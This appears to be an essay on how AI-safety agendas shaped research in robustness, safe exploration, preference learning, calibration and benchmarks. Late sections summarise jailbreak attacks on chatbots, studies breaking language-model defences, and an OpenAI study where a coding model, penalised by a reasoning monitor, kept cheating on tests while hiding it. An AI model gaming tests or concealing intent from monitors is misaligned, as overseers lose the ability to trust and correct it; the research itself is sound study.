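In 2018 and 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a test of how accurately image classifiers label pictures with everyday kinds of damage. They started with the test photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 categories. They then applied 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each, including blur, snow, fog, digital noise and heavy compression. They measured each classifier's errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If a classifier mislabels 60% of the snowy pictures and AlexNet mislabels 80%, the classifier scores 75% on snow.

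Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University had already tested networks on blurred, noisy and compressed photographs in April 2016, two months before *Concrete Problems*. Robert Geirhos and colleagues in Germany compared people and networks on degraded images in 2017, mainly to learn how human vision differs from a machine's. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that their benchmark would help people choose classifiers for "safety-critical applications", a phrase any engineer might use.

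Earlier studies had used different corruptions at different strengths, which made their results hard to compare. ImageNet-C gave researchers a common set of corrupted images and a single summary score. After 2019, a laboratory with a new training method could easily report its ImageNet-C score, and many did. Safety-minded authors thus plausibly affected what other people worked on, even though the underlying question was old.

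Other benchmarks soon covered other kinds of shift. In 2019 Benjamin Recht, Ludwig Schmidt and others wanted to check whether a decade of published progress was real, so they collected new test photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Schmidt had also worked on Mądry's defence. In December 2020 Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from a new camera trap.

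The Recht study suggests that machine-learning researchers would have built tests of distribution shift in these years anyway, though not necessarily tests that used fog and snow. WILDS is a less independent comparison, because Open Philanthropy had supported Percy Liang, one of its senior authors, since 2017.

### Safe exploration

Safe exploration already had a standard mathematical form when the 2016 agenda appeared. An agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of collisions per run, below a limit. The simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for each collision, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Suppose that one way of driving a robot earns 100 points with 30 collisions and another earns 80 points with 20. If the limit is 25 collisions, only the second is acceptable. With a penalty of 1 point per collision, the first still scores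 higher, by 70 to 60. The second scores higher only if the penalty is above 2 points.

In 2017, Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley published constrained policy optimization, which applies the limit directly. The method changes the agent's behaviour in small steps. Before each step, it uses recent experience to predict how possible changes would affect the reward and the limited quantity, then picks the change that gains the most reward while staying within the limit. Because deep networks make these predictions approximate, the agent can still exceed the limit slightly.

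Methods for safe exploration would have been developed without the *Concrete Problems* agenda. Achiam and colleagues gave the example of a factory robot that might hurt people nearby while it learns. To support the claim that safe exploration matters, they cited both *Concrete Problems* and a 2012 paper on the subject that Abbeel had co-written, so his interest evidently predated the agenda. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues at ETH Zurich published a different method, with stability guarantees, in the same month as Achiam's paper. In early 2018 a DeepMind group published another, intended for physical systems such as data-centre cooling.

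The benchmark, Safety Gym, is more closely connected to the agenda, because Amodei worked on both. He and his colleagues had suggested a collection of simulated environments with traps in them, and in November 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Amodei, all at OpenAI, released one. Its simulated robots must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without running into hazards.

In Safety Gym, constrained policy optimization often broke the limits. An older technique, which raises the penalty whenever the agent exceeds its limit and lowers it otherwise, did better. Researchers each testing their own method on their own robot could easily have missed this. Roboticists would surely have agreed on a common test eventually, but nothing comparable to Safety Gym was in wide use in 2019.

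### Two lines with a thinner ancestry

Learning from human preferences, unlike calibration, looks at first like research that would not have happened without safety concerns. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* in June 2017. It openly discusses the worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from human values, and cites Bostrom and *Concrete Problems*. Its stated safety motive is as clear as any in these years.

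Their method replaces a written reward with a learned one. A person watches two clips of an agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network assigns a reward to every moment, and its training assumes that the person prefers clip A with probability

exp(RA) / (exp(RA) + exp(RB))

where RA and RB are the total rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 5 and 4, the predicted chance of choosing A is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the person's choices, and the agent meanwhile learns to earn them. In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Nobody had to write a formula for a backflip.

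Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they followed the basic approach of Riad Akrour and others, who had used comparisons to teach simpler robots a few years earlier. Researchers had published steadily since the early 2010s in the robot-learning clusters that Toner and Acharya examined, and the three most cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009.

In 2017, a group with motives other than safety was also combining deep learning with human feedback. That September, Garrett Warnell of the US Army Research Laboratory, Peter Stone and others presented Deep TAMER, in which a person gives an agent live approval or disapproval. The agent learned to play a bowling video game in about 15 minutes.

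The persistence of OpenAI's safety teams seems harder to replace. They applied the comparison method to language models from 2019 onwards, when it was far from obvious that it would be useful. In early 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have had a strong reason to find something similar. A reasonable but uncertain guess is that, without the safety teams, finding it would have taken a year or two longer.

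Research on penalties for side effects is the line least likely to have happened anyway. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which compares the situations an agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about if it had done nothing. If a room has 20 possible arrangements and breaking a vase puts 10 of them out of reach, the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5. There is no penalty for moving a chair, because the agent can move it back. In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related penalty based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

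Both groups worked on the problem that Amodei and colleagues had described with penalising all change. Roboticists had studied reversible actions before, but mostly to protect the robot while it learned. Few people outside the safety community were trying to define side effects in general, and no commercial product depended on such a definition. Without the agendas, this literature would probably have been much smaller or started years later.

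### How much time does extra research save?

Suppose researchers publish 200 papers a year on a topic, and authors motivated by safety write 20 of them each year for five years, or 100 in all. If half of those 100 would have appeared anyway, from the same authors or from others, the safety motive added 50 papers, equal to three months of research on the topic.

| Share that would have appeared anyway | Extra papers | Equivalent output |
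|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 18 days |
| 50% | 50 | 3 months |
| 10% | 90 | 5.4 months |

Even under the generous assumption in the last row, the 50 papers would have advanced the hypothetical field by less than half a year. Adversarial robustness was a larger field, so they would have advanced it by less.

The result is very different for a small topic. If researchers publish 25 papers a year on side effects, and 10 of those exist only because of the safety motive, then 15 a year would have appeared anyway. At that rate, the 50 extra papers would take more than three years to produce. By this estimate, an agenda does more good by drawing a few people to a neglected problem than by drawing the same people to a popular one.

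The calculation gives every paper equal weight, although papers differ in value. The seven defences that relied on hidden gradients together count seven times as much as the paper that exposed them. Extra papers may also displace useful work on other problems.

Counting only the papers that safety authors added also leaves out a benchmark's effect on other researchers. In the imaginary field, other authors write 180 papers a year. If a shared test shifts a tenth of those papers to a better question, that makes 18 papers a year, or 90 over five years, nearly twice the 50 that the safety authors added themselves. ImageNet-C and the tests that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed could have had this effect, even if other people would have invented every method in the papers that introduced them.

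A benchmark can also misdirect research. Gilmer and colleagues found it "disquieting" that one measure dominated research on defences, especially since later work had shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. Researchers improved their scores on this measure, or believed they had, but the attackers they cited as their reason for the work did not have to follow the benchmark's rules.

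## How much did the relabeled work help against the risks that motivated it?

A paper on robustness or calibration reduces the risk from advanced AI only if its lessons apply to systems far more capable than those tested. In 2020, people who worried about that risk disagreed about how often this happens. Some thought research with other aims would contribute little, while others thought academia was so large that even a small useful fraction of its work would make a significant contribution.

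### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, took the second position in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). He published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of its readers favoured AI safety partly because so few people seemed to work on it. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had put the number at fewer than 100 worldwide. Leech thought such figures were too low because they left out academics who worked on related problems for other reasons.

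He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the share of their work that was relevant to safety, he used a rough formula:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the part of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, by which Leech meant controlling artificial general intelligence. He assumed that this academic work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the long-term problem.

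To illustrate the model with invented percentages, suppose there are 90,000 academics, with C at 95%, S at 2%, CS at 5% and SL at 10%. The relevant share is 0.675%, or about 608 people, who count as about 122 after the discount. Leech cited a review of safety research from 2019 that covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community. On these assumptions, the two groups would contribute about equally. But if SL is 1% instead of 10%, the academics count as only 12 people.

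Leech concluded that academia contributed at least as much as the dedicated safety community, to within an order of magnitude, and that its share would probably grow. He was confident that the contribution was notable but not confident in any particular figure, and he warned readers not to trust his model's averages. He considered the estimate conservative because it left out industry, most other academic fields, and indirect benefits such as training students.

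As a check, Leech listed academic work that had turned out to matter for the long-term problem. The list included AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. Most of the examples come from outside the fields that the agendas relabeled, though adversarial training is an exception. The list is therefore better evidence that academic work in general was useful than that work on robustness or calibration was.

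### The 70% reply

A commenter called Buck, almost certainly Buck Shlegeris, replied in detail. Shlegeris had won first prize on the same forum a few months earlier for an essay on why he worked on AI safety, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020*. He gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the two groups' relative contributions. He guessed that the safety community did something like 70% of the work, weighted by its value.

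This implies a much larger discount than 80%, about 92% with the invented figures above. Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had found nine academic contributions in two decades, but had named two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more important. One of those two was about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that search for ways to achieve goals of their own.

Leech agreed that weighting work by value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone knew of a review that would allow this. He had listed only examples he knew, and took it as a good sign that someone with his limited knowledge of AI could name nine. In a later comment he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

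The two estimates are closer than they seem from the argument. Even if Shlegeris was right, people outside the safety community produced nearly a third of the value, most of them without trying to. Neither man had measured value, so Shlegeris's figure is as much a guess as Leech's discount, and Shlegeris belonged to the group that his own estimate favours.

They disagreed mainly about whether work aimed at something else solves the core problems. Shlegeris thought that alignment probably needs "really focused attention". Leech acknowledged that his model would fail if short-term and long-term safety were two separate kinds of problem, because SL would then be close to zero and the number of academics would hardly matter.

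Another commenter took a middle position, suggesting that general progress in a field makes every nearby problem easier at first, then helps less and less with problems outside the field's main interests. This seems to fit the relabeled work fairly well. A large field provides shared software, standard measures and trained researchers, all of which help someone who wants to test a detector of deceptive behaviour. Another small improvement in sorting blurry photographs would probably help them little.

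### Critch's scores

Leech's formula treats all short-term safety research alike. Later in 2020, Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored ten fields separately. Critch, an AI researcher who had spent two years writing a research agenda on existential risk, called the scores "entirely subjective". Five of the fields appear below.

| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
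|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Minimising side effects | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Helpfulness measures how much contributions to a field would reduce existential risk, considering everyone who might use the results. Neglect measures how far technical progress fell short of what Critch thought necessary, so a field that attracts a lot of attention can still score high on neglect.

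Critch thought that robustness to distribution shift had never been very neglected and never would be, because technology companies can't sell products that break whenever conditions change. The partial exception was reinforcement learning, where he said robustness had been somewhat neglected but had improved since 2015, "partly thanks to AI safety (broadly construed) taking off". This is one informed person's impression, but it supports the idea that the label had redirected some research.

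Critch scored the field's helpfulness so low for two reasons. He expected companies to use progress in robustness mainly to deploy more AI sooner. He also thought researchers in the field rarely considered how society works and so did not see the effects of the technology they were helping to build.

A commenter questioned the first reason, which depends on how companies decide when to launch. Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at zero and improve by one point a year, and robustness research then adds two points to reliability.

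| Launch rule | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 5 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 3, reliability 5 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 10 | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 4, reliability 6 |

Under the first rule, the research brings the launch forward by two years and makes the product no safer. Under the second, it brings the launch forward by one year and makes the product somewhat safer. Critch replied that reliability outweighs other considerations so heavily in real decisions that the first rule is roughly correct. That may be true of medical devices, but it is harder to believe of chatbots, which companies released while warning that they made things up.

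Critch still thought people worried about existential risk should learn about the field, and gave it 4/10 for educational value. He reasoned that AI systems might perform some operations a million times. For a 55% chance that none of those million runs causes a disaster, each must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%. He wrote that knowing whether something that was safe 1,000 times in a controlled setting will stay safe as the setting changes is a robustness question.

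The same commenter found this puzzling, since robustness research more or less exists to answer that kind of question. Critch's low score makes more sense as a judgment of what the field was doing in 2020 than of what it could do. He also gave a much higher score to minimising side effects, although that field was far smaller than robustness. By his scores, the agendas did more good by starting new research than by relabeling existing work.

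### Measuring safety against capabilities

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement, by testing whether models get better on safety tests simply by becoming more capable. If they do, a developer can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The method applies a rule that Hendrycks, a co-author, had proposed in 2022, that safety research should improve safety without raising general capabilities.

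Ren and colleagues first gave each language model a single score for capabilities. They collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is the sum of its rescaled results under those weights.

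This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants. The published scores range from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety test, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Their capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treated anything below 40% as low.

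Tests of whether people like a model's answers correlated highly with capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Correlations with the amount of computation used in training were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that these popular measures of alignment mostly track capabilities.

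How closely calibration tracks capabilities depends on the measure. The Brier score correlates strongly with capabilities, as its formula would suggest, since it rewards a model for being right more often. A measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy has only a weak correlation with them.

Robustness benchmarks also differ in how much general capability improves their scores. More capable models do better on older language tests that use tricky or reworded sentences to cause mistakes, but capability helps much less against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its restrictions. Two benchmarks can therefore both be described as measuring "robustness" when only one measures something that larger models don't already provide.

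Ren and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which safety tests would be separate from capabilities. They set out plausible verbal arguments on both sides and found them a poor guide. This raises doubts about the 2021 agenda's use of verbal arguments to connect image robustness and anomaly detection to the risks of advanced AI.

### What a correlation can show

A high correlation between safety scores and capabilities is good evidence that a rising safety score doesn't by itself show that safety research caused it. It is weaker evidence that capabilities caused the rise. The companies that train the most capable models also tend to spend the most on making them safe, so some of the correlation could come from that work. The correlation also doesn't show whether a particular method works. A technique that greatly improves a model's safety score without changing its capabilities is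 progress, even if the two usually rise together.

Another objection is that Spearman's correlation ignores slopes, because it uses only the order of the models, not the size of the differences between them. In the following invented example, both safety tests have a 90% correlation with capabilities.

| Model, from least to most capable | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50.0% |
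| 2 | 60% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 55% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 75% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 90% | 50.4% |

More capable models are far safer by test A, so waiting for better models might solve most of that problem. By test B they are barely safer, so safety researchers would still have nearly all the work to do. Ren and colleagues seem to have recognised this difference, because their illustration of a benchmark open to safetywashing has both a high correlation and a steep slope. But readers can't tell the two cases apart from the correlations they report.

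The correlation between capability and safety also depends on the range of models compared. It can be high when the comparison includes both a tiny model and one hundreds of times larger, even if capability is a poor predictor of which of two leading models, usually the ones people worry about, is safer.

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capabilities does not show that a benchmark is good. A test that scored models by flipping coins would be unrelated to capabilities and also useless. A low correlation does suggest that commercial progress won't improve the property by accident, so safety researchers have something to add, but it doesn't show that their work would reduce any serious risk.

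### Robustness after the move to language models

The 2021 agenda's case for studying image classifiers depended on some of the findings applying to other systems. Language models provided a test of this within a few years, but only a partial one, because today's models may differ from the systems whose risks most motivated the agenda.

Attacks developed for image classifiers carried over to newer models better than defences did. In 2023, researchers adapted gradient-based search from images to text and used it to find strings that made chatbots misbehave. Models that accept pictures as well as text have much the same weakness as the old classifiers, because an attacker can adjust a picture's pixels to influence what the model writes.

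Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on defences had progressed slowly even against small changes to images, and that language models made every part of the problem worse. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped write the 2021 agenda, was a co-author.

Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers can state exactly which changes an attacker may make and what counts as a mistake. But an attacker can write almost anything to a chatbot, and reasonable people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Searching through possible sentences is also harder than adjusting pixels, so an automatic attack may fail because the search was poor rather than because the model is secure.

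Results on images support the complaint about slow progress. The best published accuracy under attack on small photographs rose from about 46% with Mądry's defence in 2017 to a little over 70% in 2024, despite very many papers on what is one of the simplest versions of the problem.

Later in 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) tested 12 defences for language models. The inventors of most of them had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. This closely resembles what happened in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences for image classifiers. Newer researchers had repeated an old mistake, but people who had spent years studying image classifiers knew how to expose it, and that knowledge may be the most useful thing the field passed on.

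Some newer defences have done better. In early 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a system that uses separate classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's replies. In Anthropic's own automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Anthropic trained the classifiers on generated examples of forbidden and permitted text, so the system draws little on methods for protecting images against tiny shifts in colour. It is closer to another item in the 2021 agenda, detectors that catch people misusing a system.

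### Learned rewards and monitors

The agenda had also argued that a system searching for a high score from a learned reward would find the reward's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested this with language models. John Schulman was another author of the 2021 agenda. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly and checked how the large model scored them.

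When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write, and equals the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best of 10 answers then gains about 0.83 points, and the best of 150 gains 1 point. The best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, although its score from the smaller model is the highest of the three.

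The results from Gao and colleagues are good evidence for the problem the agenda described, but much weaker evidence for the connection to adversarial robustness research. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, and companies have many other reasons to want both. Gao and colleagues did not test whether methods developed for image classifiers would help.

The agenda's warning about monitors also held up. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers had one language model read the written reasoning of another that was learning to program, and look for signs that it was cheating on its tests. The monitor worked well at first, because the programming model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat. But when the researchers also heavily penalised the programming model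 for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

Hendrycks and colleagues had predicted this kind of evasion in 2021. The monitor, however, was a general-purpose language model that could read text and recognize cheating, rather than an anomaly detector of the older kind. Monitoring was possible in this case mostly because of research on capabilities.

### Calibration after the move to language models

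Calibration methods worked better. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Training with human feedback made the probabilities less reliable, but dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 largely corrected them. This is temperature scaling, the method that Guo and colleagues had used on image classifiers in 2017. In 2023, OpenAI reported a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4, whose expected calibration error on a set of exam questions rose from 0.7 percentage points before its final training to 7.4 afterwards.

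Those tests are close to the original problem, because choosing among four answers is much like choosing among 100 categories of photograph. But when a model writes its answer freely, it assigns probabilities to words, so it might split its probability between "Paris" and "the capital of France" despite having high confidence in the fact.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. If nine answers out of ten agree, the entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, is about 0.33. If the answers split four, three and three, it is about 1.09, and the model is probably guessing. Yarin Gal, a co-author, also worked on the older uncertainty research, so the connection between the two is unusually direct. The method can't catch a model that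 gives the same wrong answer every time.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) returned to an even older idea. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so models do better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points and a correct one earns 1. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. C. K. Chow had worked out essentially the same rule for text recognisers by 1970.

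Calibration research transferred well to problems that companies already wanted to solve, since customers dislike confident mistakes. It helps less with the agenda's concern about systems that deceive people, because calibration methods all assume that a model's answers or probabilities reflect what it has learned. A system trying to mislead its operators could also misstate its confidence.
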